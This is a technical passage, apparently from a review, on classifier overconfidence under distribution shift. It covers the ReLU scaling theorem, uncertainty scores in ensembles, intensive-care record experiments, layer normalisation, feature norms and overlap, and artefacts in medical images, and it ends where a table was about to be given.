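In the satellite experiment, confidence rose for only a few of the encoders, and it is not clear why. For one kind of shift, however, Hein and colleagues prove that confidence must rise. In a very common type of classifier, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes confidence approach 1, whatever data the classifier learned from.

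### A patchwork of linear pieces

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *t*), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the logits are weighted sums of the network's inputs plus constants. When a unit switches, the weights in those sums change.

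The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region *l*, the logits are

$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l,$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row of weights per class and $a^l$ has one constant per class. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give a simple picture of this. They trained a ReLU network with 12 hidden units to trace a circle, and its output was a polygon with 12 corners.

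The outermost regions extend to infinity, so the weights that apply at the edge of the training data may still apply at any distance. For example, a hypothetical network chooses between "ill" and "well" from a single measurement *x*. It has one hidden unit, max(0, *x* − 2), whose output is the logit for "ill". The logit for "well" is always 0. The training data lie between 0 and 4, where confidence is at most 0.881.

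| *x* | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

The network is more confident at 7 than at any point where it had data, though nothing in the training set supports this confidence. The logit difference keeps growing linearly, and softmax turns a large difference into near certainty.

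### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 3.1. It covers networks with ReLU activations or leaky ReLU activations, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. The networks can have fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, and average or max pooling. If no region's matrix $V^l$ contains two identical rows, then for almost any input *x*, the probability that the network assigns to some class at α*x* tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows without limit.

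The proof first shows that the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. The ray from the origin through *x* therefore cannot leave a region and come back later, so it visits each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, one of them must be the last.

In this last region, the logit of class *k* is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of weights for that class and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum. Let *k*\* be the class whose logit grows fastest. Its probability is

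$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_j,\, x\rangle - (a_{k^*} - a_j)}}.$$

Every $\langle v_{k^*} - v_j, x\rangle$ is positive, so each term of the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1. The constants $a_k$ do not change this limit, because they stay fixed while the part that depends on α grows.

The condition that the rows be distinct rules out ties in all but exceptional directions, which is why the theorem applies to "almost any" input. If two classes had the same weights and their logits grew fastest, the difference between those logits would stay constant and confidence would settle below 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the output is constant anyway, and a violation in one region would affect only the rays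 that end there.

The theorem is about a limit, so confidence need not rise at every step. The ray may cross from one predicted class to another, and with two classes confidence drops to 0.5 at the crossing. The network's confidence can eventually approach 1 for a class to which it assigned a low probability at the original input.

### Temperature scaling and radial basis functions

Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. Dividing all logits by 2 halves the logit difference, so the input has to be further out to produce the same confidence. In the example, confidence reaches 0.99995 at *x* = 22 instead of *x* = 12. A temperature of 100 would move this point to *x* = 1,002, but the limit is still 1 at any fixed temperature. Hein and colleagues add that an option to reject uncertain inputs does not help either, since the network gives these inputs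 high confidence. They conclude that only changing the architecture can solve the problem.

A radial basis function network, with its bumps centred on the training inputs, behaves very differently. For *N* training inputs, its logits are

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from the data every bump, and therefore every logit, is close to zero, so each of the *K* classes has a probability close to 1/*K*. Theorem 3.2 states how far is far enough. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance from *x* to the nearest training input, and let *A* be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/*K* as long as

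$$r_{\min}^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, γ = 1, *A* = 10 and ε = 0.01 (invented values), the required distance is about 2.2. Beyond it, no class has a probability above 0.11. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from combining softmax with logits that grow without limit, not from softmax alone.

Theorem 3.1 gives no comparable distance. It guarantees that confidence becomes high somewhere along the ray, but the scaling factor required could be 2 or a billion, depending on the network.

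### Uncertainty scores from one or several networks

In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà extended the theory to measures of uncertainty other than confidence and to averages of several networks. They also used a more realistic kind of scaling, multiplying only one feature of the input.

The main assumption is that in the final region, every feature, including the scaled one, has a non-zero weight in every logit. The class probabilities then approach fixed values as the scaled feature grows. If that feature also has a different weight for each class, the probability of one class tends to 1, as in Theorem 3.1. If two leading classes share the same weight, confidence can settle below 1.

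Ulmer and Cinà study four scores computed from the predictions of several networks: the largest class probability after averaging across networks, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and mutual information, which estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. They prove that all four converge to fixed values as the feature grows, provided every network meets the assumption. The result covers ensembles and methods that draw several sets of weights from one trained model.

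An uncertainty score that stops changing can settle at a high or low value. Suppose five networks each become certain about a distant input, three choosing "ill" and two "well". The average probability of "ill" settles at 0.6 and the entropy at 0.673, close to its maximum of 0.693 for two classes. This ensemble would correctly report high uncertainty. If all five networks chose "ill", however, the average would tend to 1 and the entropy to 0. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably detect shifted inputs, but the theorem shows only that the scores stop responding to distance. They leave open how much the networks disagree, which determines whether the scores settle high or low.

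In the first version of their paper, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) claimed that single networks and ensembles always become highly certain. They assumed that increasing a feature always moves each class probability in the same direction over an unbounded range. In the published version, they replaced this with the assumption about non-zero weights and weakened the conclusion for ensembles.

The newer assumption can also fail. If the boundary between two classes runs parallel to a feature's axis, scaling that feature moves the input along the boundary and does not change the decision. In one synthetic example, about 6.3 per cent of the plotted points lay in a region where some weight was zero. The theory does not cover categorical features, such as blood group, because their values cannot be scaled towards infinity.

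### Scaling one value in intensive-care records

Medical records are well suited to testing the theory because they consist largely of numbers without a firm upper limit. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran such a test in *Trust Issues*, before the proof for single features appeared. They trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay whether the patient would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a medical centre in Boston, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each stay had 588 features, calculated from series of measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose.

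The researchers picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They then checked whether they could use the model's uncertainty to tell the altered records from the originals. For each factor and each model, they repeated this 100 times with different features and averaged the AUROC. If an uncertainty measure is useful, its AUROC should rise as the factor grows.

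With most models, the AUROC instead fell as the factor grew and ended far below 0.5, so the models were usually more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. This was true of ordinary networks, networks with recalibrated outputs, ensembles, and logistic regression. Logistic regression is the simplest case of the mechanism because it has no hidden layers, and a single linear region covers all possible inputs.

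Of the four methods that did better, two measure how unusual the input is instead of using a classifier's uncertainty, so an extreme value raises their scores directly. One is an autoencoder, which compresses a record, reconstructs it and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The other is probabilistic principal component analysis, which estimates how likely a record is under a simple model of the training data.

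The other two exceptions are classifiers. The anchored ensemble keeps each network close to a different random set of weights, which Ulmer and colleagues think makes the networks disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. This fits the later theory, in which disagreement determines where the scores settle. The other, Bayes-by-Backprop, learns a distribution over weights instead of a single value for each. It predicted mortality poorly, with an AUROC of 0.628 on MIMIC-III and 0.611 on eICU, compared with about 0.85 for the ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected the corrupted records because it had not learned its main task properly.

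*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the scaling test with newer versions of the two collections and reported the AUROC for each factor. The table shows how well the largest softmax probability detected the altered records.

| Records | Network | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Fully connected | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| eICU | Residual | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
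| eICU | Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| MIMIC-IV | Fully connected | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.218 |
| MIMIC-IV | Residual | 0.522 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| MIMIC-IV | Transformer | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.629 |

An AUROC of 0.142 means that when an altered record was paired with an original one, the network was more confident about the altered record about 86 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling made practically no difference, because with two classes it does not change the order of the confidences.

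The networks' features still contained the information needed to detect the altered records. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from those features, had AUROCs of 0.744, 0.889 and 0.913 for the residual network on eICU. A method that detects extreme values well may still fail on new content, as this one did on unseen subtypes in the networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch.

The 2023 study also tested a shift between real datasets, without scaling the inputs. Networks trained on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single medical centre, were tested on eICU patients from many hospitals. The fully connected network was much more confident about the eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients, with an AUROC of 0.134. When the network was trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.512, perhaps because eICU is more varied. This shows that confidence can rise on real records, but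 not that extreme values caused the rise or that the confidence was misplaced. In the 2020 study, mortality predictions transferred well between MIMIC-III and eICU, even though the two datasets hardly overlapped.

Both scaling tests measured shift detection. An AUROC below 0.5 is good evidence that confidence rose, but it does not show how large the calibration gap became, because neither test compared confidence with accuracy on the altered records.

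### Other activations, layer normalisation and transformers

The proof by Hein and colleagues requires ReLU-type activations, but many current networks use others. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) gives a more general result that applies to any network whose last layer is linear. If such a network's confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled, at least one of the features entering the last layer must grow without limit. If the features stay within fixed limits, the network's confidence therefore cannot exceed some fixed value below 1.

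Sigmoid and tanh activations provide such limits because their outputs level off for very large inputs. GELU, an activation common in transformers, is a less clear case. It resembles a smoothed ReLU, growing almost linearly for large positive inputs and approaching zero for large negative ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theory extends to it.

Rocha and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned the function $x^2$ from values between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network usually contains units that face in both directions. In one GELU network with 64 hidden units, 34 grew to the right and 30 to the left, and the output far outside the training range rose on both sides in nearly straight lines. Of 15 trained GELU networks of several sizes, 14 behaved this way. A sigmoid network instead levelled off near 20 on one side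 and 23 on the other. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes. If the logits of a GELU classifier grow in the same way and at different rates, its confidence will tend to 1, as in a ReLU network.

Layer normalisation has a larger effect than the choice between ReLU and GELU. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. If scaling the input multiplies all values in a layer by roughly the same factor, normalisation removes that factor.

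Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. The expected prediction of such a network, averaged over random starting weights, is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where *X* and *Y* are the training inputs and targets and Θ is a measure of similarity that depends on the architecture. In a fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation, the similarity to a training input can grow without limit as *x* moves away, and the researchers show that some training sets then produce arbitrarily large predictions. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the similarity bounded, so the prediction is bounded for every training set. The bounded result also holds for GELU and Swish, a similar activation.

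Ziomek and colleagues then trained networks of ordinary size. On simple curves, ReLU networks continued in a straight line outside the training range, while those with one layer normalisation soon levelled off. For protein data, they trained networks on molecules with a smaller surface area and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the larger molecules, compared with 31 per cent for networks without it, although the two kinds performed almost equally well on the smaller ones.

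Both the theory and the experiments concern regression, and a classifier with bounded logits can still be very confident. If the logit difference levels off at 6, confidence levels off at 0.998. The size of the bound also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, even with layer normalisation, some of the parameter settings that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs. Their guarantee relies on gradient descent from random starting weights to avoid such settings.

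Layer normalisation may explain why the transformer did better in the intensive-care test, since transformers normally contain it. The residual network used batch normalisation, which after training applies stored constants and so does not shrink a large input. The 2023 study instead attributes the result to the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer account for relations between features. No experiment has distinguished between the two explanations. In a two-dimensional example from the same study, the transformer's confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others, so its architecture does not always prevent high confidence on distant inputs.

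The link between confidence and extreme features also suggests a way to detect affected inputs. In the 2024 paper, Azizmalayeri and colleagues set a threshold slightly above nearly all feature values on ordinary validation data and added the total excess over this threshold to an existing detection score. When that score was the largest softmax probability, the change improved the AUROC on artificially scaled inputs by an average of 45.6 per cent over five tabular datasets. The method flags inputs but leaves the reported confidence unchanged, so a user shown only the prediction and its confidence would still see a value close to 1.

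### Where the proof applies

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, and multiplying an image by 10 pushes most of them out of it. Hein and colleagues point out that Theorem 3.1 therefore does not directly apply to images.

They nevertheless measured how much scaling their own image classifiers needed by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7 per cent still had a confidence above 95 per cent. Valid images can therefore produce very high confidence too, but this is an experimental finding about noise and does not follow from the theorem.

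In the same study, confidence usually fell on unfamiliar images that had not been scaled. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test photographs, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. The last two values are still too high for images that belong to none of its classes. Blur, fog and unseen subtypes change an image in ways that have little to do with multiplying it by a constant, so the theorem does not cover them.

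How far inputs must be scaled before confidence becomes high also varies between tabular datasets. In the 2024 experiments, multiplying a feature by 2 to 4 was enough to show overconfidence on the dry bean and wine data, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues used factors of 10 to 1,000 on the medical data. Part of the difference may come from the starting values. Ulmer and colleagues standardised their features, so multiplying a value 0.1 standard deviations above the mean by 10 moves it to only one standard deviation above, which is still ordinary.

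High confidence at an extreme value can also be correct. If a patient's risk of death keeps rising with some measurement, near certainty may be justified when that measurement is very high. Rocha and colleagues similarly note that, in regression, a ReLU network can learn the function |*x*| from a limited range and continue it beyond that range almost without error, because the true function also consists of straight lines. The theorem proves that confidence rises whether or not the true relation continues in this way.

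The mechanism matters most for inputs with no built-in maximum, such as laboratory values, sensor readings, counts and sums of money. Ulmer and colleagues list changes in a device's scaling and human or machine error as realistic causes of extreme values. For example, some hospitals report blood glucose in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, and the numbers in milligrams per decilitre are about 18 times as large. Suppose a network was trained on values in millimoles per litre with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3. A normal reading of 5.5 lies half a standard deviation below the mean, but the same reading in milligrams per decilitre is 99, about 31 standard deviations above it.

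Checking that each value is plausible before it reaches the network would catch an error of this size without relying on the network's confidence. The check would miss smaller errors and unusual combinations of individually normal values.

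## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images, and why some shifts leave it high

Pixel values are bounded, so the scaling theorem does not determine how confident a classifier will be on an unfamiliar image. In practice, its confidence usually falls. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave image classifiers inputs that belonged to none of their classes, and recorded mean confidence and the AUROC for detecting the shift. One classifier was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

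| Training images | Unfamiliar input | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |

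Every AUROC is well above 0.5, so the classifiers were usually less confident about the unfamiliar inputs than about their own test images. But their confidence was still high. Noise contains no digit, so a calibrated guess among ten classes would have a confidence of about 0.10, but the digit classifier's confidence on noise was 0.91.

The results for text were similar. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles had a mean confidence of 0.81 on tweets, with an AUROC of 0.80. On weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, its mean confidence was 0.93 and the AUROC was only 0.61.

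### Predictions drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues argue that this fall in confidence is part of a more general pattern, in which a network's predictions drift towards the best constant guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the class frequencies in the training data. These are often fairly even, so confidence usually falls as predictions approach them.

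For images, the auxiliary model behind their severity score is a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained residual network. They measure how far a prediction is from the constant guess with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class *k* and $q_k$ is the frequency of that class in the training data. They average *D* over all test inputs. With ten equally common classes, a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and the rest spread evenly has a *D* of 1.76. At a confidence of 0.6 it is 0.75, and at 0.1 it is zero.

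The tests covered eight datasets, with shifts that included corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of familiar objects, unseen subtypes, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. On all eight, predictions moved closer to the constant guess as the shift became more severe. The same pattern appeared in networks that predicted a number and its likely spread. The predicted spread grew with the shift, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink.

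Kang and colleagues point out limits to both measures. If a test set contained only the snow scenes from a varied training set, the auxiliary model would easily recognise it and give it a high severity, although the network would probably handle it well. The distance from the constant guess is informative only if the test sets have about the same mix of classes. The review data have a further weakness, because the team strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data.

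The distance also does not measure accuracy, so the drift does not show that a network stays calibrated. Su and colleagues found growing overconfidence on two of the image sets, Living-17 and Nonliving-26.

### How the signal from the input fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by weights and then adds constants, called biases, that are the same for every input. According to Kang and colleagues, the product shrinks on unfamiliar inputs until the biases dominate the output.

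The signal from an unfamiliar image shrinks because the weights respond strongly only to certain directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along those directions. For example, a unit with weights (2, 0) responds only to the first of two features. Familiar features of (3, 0) produce a signal of 6, while unfamiliar features of (1, 2.83), which have the same length, produce a signal of only 2. The next layer may weaken the signal further.

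Kang and colleagues checked each step on a small network with rotated digits and on a residual network with noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the shift grew, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and it shrank more with each layer. A smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the weights. When they calculated the output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, the remaining biases gave almost exactly the constant guess. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renderings. The trends also held for networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation.

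The biases in the last layer can represent class frequencies as logarithms. If three classes make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the training data, the corresponding biases are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. When all features are zero, the logits equal these biases and softmax returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, offer a possible reason why training produces such biases. They prove that deep linear networks with biases learn the constant guess first and only later use the input, even if all biases start at zero. They saw the same order in convolutional networks on tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the biases may no longer hold the constant guess at the end of training.

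In a simplified setting with two classes and a single bias in the last layer, Kang and colleagues show that a trained network's final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. This bias approximates the constant guess if those examples have about the same class mix as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues' theory of fading signals covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent on inputs of limited length. If these networks are sufficiently deep and wide, each layer comes to respond almost entirely to one direction. An input whose features have little component along that direction at any layer produces a small output. The theorem does not prove that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but Kang and colleagues consider it likely because training never adjusts the weights to these inputs. Their measurements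 support this for most of the shifts they tested.

### Using the drift to make a system cautious

The drift toward a constant guess could be useful if that guess led to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues used a task where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. They trained networks to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining has the highest reward under the best constant prediction.

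On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift grew, and they received considerably more reward than ordinary classifiers, which did not abstain. But the comparison puts ordinary classifiers at a disadvantage, because they can abstain only if a developer adds a confidence threshold. Under these rewards, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. Kang and colleagues added a threshold only to a reference classifier that they had also recalibrated on the shifted data, so the experiment does not show how well an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would have done.

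### Length and direction of the feature vector

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain falling confidence through the geometry of the last layer. Leaving biases aside, the logit of class *k* is

$$w_k^{\top} z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector of the class, $z$ is the vector of features entering the last layer and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The length of *z*, called the feature norm, appears in every logit. Halving it halves all the logits, just as a temperature of 2 would. The difference is that temperature scaling uses the same constant for every input, while the feature norm varies from one input to the next. The cosine measures how well the pattern of features matches a class.

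Pearce and colleagues found that the weight vectors in trained networks have similar lengths and point about as far from one another as possible, except that the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, are somewhat closer together. With three classes, evenly spaced vectors are 120 degrees apart.

Suppose three such vectors, for classes A, B and C, each have length 1. A familiar image of class A has a feature vector with norm 6 that points exactly along A. Its logits are 6, −3 and −3, so its confidence is 0.9998. The table shows what happens when the feature vector gets shorter or turns towards B.

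| Feature norm | Angle from A | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 0° | 0.978 |
| 1.5 | 0° | 0.826 |
| 6 | 40° | 0.972 |
| 3 | 40° | 0.851 |
| 12 | 40° | 0.9992 |

Halving the norm or turning the vector by 40 degrees lowers confidence by less than three points. Doing both lowers it by 15.

In networks trained on several standard image sets, unfamiliar images tended to produce shorter feature vectors that matched every class less well. Pearce and colleagues think this happens because a deep network works as a filter. Its last layer keeps the features that separate the training classes and loses most other information. An unfamiliar image usually lacks some of those features or combines them in an unusual way.

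To test the filter more directly, the researchers also trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence looked like noisy digits. In another experiment, they fixed the weight vectors of the last layer in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digit classes. Accuracy was about 99.5 per cent every time, but confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the fixed vectors were evenly spread or when the network could learn its own arrangement. Accuracy on familiar images therefore gives little indication of how confidence will respond to unfamiliar ones.

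### Scaled inputs and the growing calibration gap

The last row of the example table shows how this account fits with the scaling theorem. Multiplying an input to a ReLU network by a large number lengthens the feature vector and leaves its direction almost unchanged, so confidence rises. Unfamiliar content with ordinary pixel values tends to shorten the vector or change its direction, so the same network can become less confident.

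Pearce and colleagues warn that the two-dimensional plots researchers often use to illustrate overconfidence give the wrong impression of image classifiers. A network with only two input numbers has hardly any features to extract, and the obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training example.

Rocha and colleagues likewise conclude that growing and constant outputs occur in different settings. They expect growth mainly in regression networks without normalisation layers. They give three reasons why the networks that Kang and colleagues tested converge to constant outputs: normalisation limits the features, little more than the biases contributes to the output for distant inputs, and softmax outputs must lie between 0 and 1. The softmax limit does not keep confidence low, because a probability can still approach 1.

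The geometry also shows how confidence can fall and still be far too high. Suppose a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.999 on a familiar digit and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The logit of the predicted class is then 9.1 higher than the others. If that lead halves to about 4.5, confidence falls by only nine points, to the 0.91 that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on noise. But a correct prediction becomes wrong as soon as another class has the highest logit. If a shift turns many feature vectors past a class boundary without shortening them much, accuracy therefore falls steeply and confidence only a little.

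### Recent tests of the feature norm

Newer studies disagree about whether unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that they do, even after ordinary cross-entropy training. The paper plots the features of a classifier trained with only two features in its last layer, and unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the origin than familiar ones.

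Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, found the same in networks that learn without labels. These networks learn to map two altered copies of an image to feature vectors that point in similar directions. After training on CIFAR-10, the vectors were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, CIFAR-10 images had the shorter vectors. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify from their nearest neighbours, and human labellers agreed more about them.

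Draganov and colleagues explain this differently from Kang and colleagues. The training loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so each training step pushes a vector sideways, which makes it slightly longer. Common features receive more of these steps, so they grow more. These networks have no softmax layer, so the results show that the feature norm contains information about familiarity, but not that it controls a classifier's confidence.

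The main evidence that unfamiliar images don't always have small feature norms comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). In large ImageNet classifiers, both with and without pretraining on larger collections, photographs of unfamiliar objects often had larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs. Noise and plain single-colour images tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein note that earlier evidence for small norms came mostly from simple networks with unusually long training.

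Confidence was still lower on many of the unfamiliar photographs. Across 44 classifiers, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images rejected an average of 41 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Where the feature norm had not fallen, the direction of the feature vector presumably lowered confidence, although Müller and Hein did not test this. The feature norm seems to explain low confidence on noise and in many small networks, but not large networks' low confidence on natural photographs.

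A small norm can also make other methods of shift detection fail. In one classifier, Müller and Hein halved the length of the feature vectors of unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance, which should be large for unfamiliar inputs, then detected none of them. Setting every feature vector to length 1 before calculating the distance improved detection in 41 of the 44 classifiers.

### Feature overlap

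A network's confidence can fall only if the unfamiliar image produces a different feature vector from a familiar one. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. A network that has learned to tell digits from one another may discard the information that distinguishes a digit from some other shape, so that both produce the same vector. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. Every score calculated from that vector, including confidence, is then the same for both images.

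Researchers tried to measure how often overlap causes shift detection to fail. They trained residual networks on each of five image sets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They then compared two uncertainty scores: the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and a density score that measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with those of the training images.

When the density score flags an unfamiliar image that entropy misses, the image's feature vector lies outside the familiar ones but in a region of high confidence. Pearce and colleagues attribute these failures to extrapolation, and whatever the density score misses to overlap. The average AUROC was 0.884 for entropy and 0.926 for density. Entropy therefore fell 11.6 points short of a perfect score, with 4.2 points attributed to extrapolation and 7.4 to overlap.

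| Training images | AUROC points lost to extrapolation | AUROC points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Extrapolation caused most of the loss on the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap caused most of it on the three datasets of colour photographs. Overlap therefore seems to be the larger problem for realistic images.

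These figures are estimates. The extrapolation column also includes the effect of ambiguous familiar images, which rightly have low confidence and so make unfamiliar images stand out less. The overlap column is a remainder, so any weakness in the density score makes it larger. The density score models the training features as a mixture of normal distributions, but Müller and Hein later found that the features of many large networks depart strongly from normal distributions. It is unclear how much this matters here, because Pearce and colleagues used smaller networks and a more flexible model than the one Müller and Hein examined.

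Overlap may also explain why feature distance failed to detect unseen subtypes in the networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch. The satellite encoders tested by Lehmann and colleagues may have had a related problem, since their features stayed arranged in much the same way when the images were corrupted.

Pretraining on a large and varied collection of images seems to reduce overlap, because a network that has had to distinguish many kinds of object keeps more information. Pearce and colleagues repeated their test with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants. The density score had an average AUROC of 1.000, so almost no error could be attributed to overlap. The test was easy, however, because satellite images look nothing like flowers. Su and colleagues' pretrained network was much less reliable at detecting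 unseen subtypes.

### Changes that imitate or strengthen learned features

Complete overlap leaves confidence unchanged. Confidence rises only if a change makes an image match the network's features better. Adversarial images do this by design, because an attacker calculates small pixel changes that push the network towards a wrong answer. When Kang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier, its predictions moved away from the class frequencies, and the signal was stronger than normal at every layer.

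*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared adversarial images with ordinary unfamiliar ones on 14 image classifiers. Confidence detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890 and CIFAR-100 photographs with 0.853. For adversarial images, the AUROC was 0.370 when the attack could change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, and 0.023 when the limit was 8. At that limit, confidence was almost always higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

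The features still gave evidence of an attack. The study applied small changes to each image and measured how far its features moved, which separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. The attacks were not designed to evade this measure, so ones that were might be harder to detect.

Image noise can have a similar effect without an attacker. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blur weakened the signal in its layers and moved its predictions towards the constant guess. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, strengthened the signal and raised the estimated age. They suspect, but did not test, that the network had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. This would explain the opposite effects, because blur removes texture and impulse noise adds it.

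### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Medical images often contain objects unrelated to the patient's condition, such as a ruler laid beside a mole. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, studied how such artefacts affect diagnosis and confidence. They trained networks only on images without artefacts, then tested them on 250 skin images with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with annotations. They also made a copy of each test image without the artefact, filling the gap with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. Any difference between a network's predictions for the two versions should therefore come from the artefact or, less likely, from traces of the editing.

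In some cases, removing the artefact changed the diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas show two skin images, one diagnosed correctly only with the ruler and the other only without it. The networks could be as confident about images with artefacts as about familiar ones. One explanation Anthony and Kamnitsas propose is that if a ruler resembles an intensity pattern linked to a diagnosis in the training data, it can trigger the same features and raise confidence in that diagnosis. They also mention the scaling theorem as a possible cause, but that seems less likely, since a ruler does not magnify an image's pixel values.

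The table gives the AUROC of the largest softmax probability and of the Mahalanobis distance for both detection tasks. ResNet-18 is a residual network, and VGG-16 is an older convolutional design.

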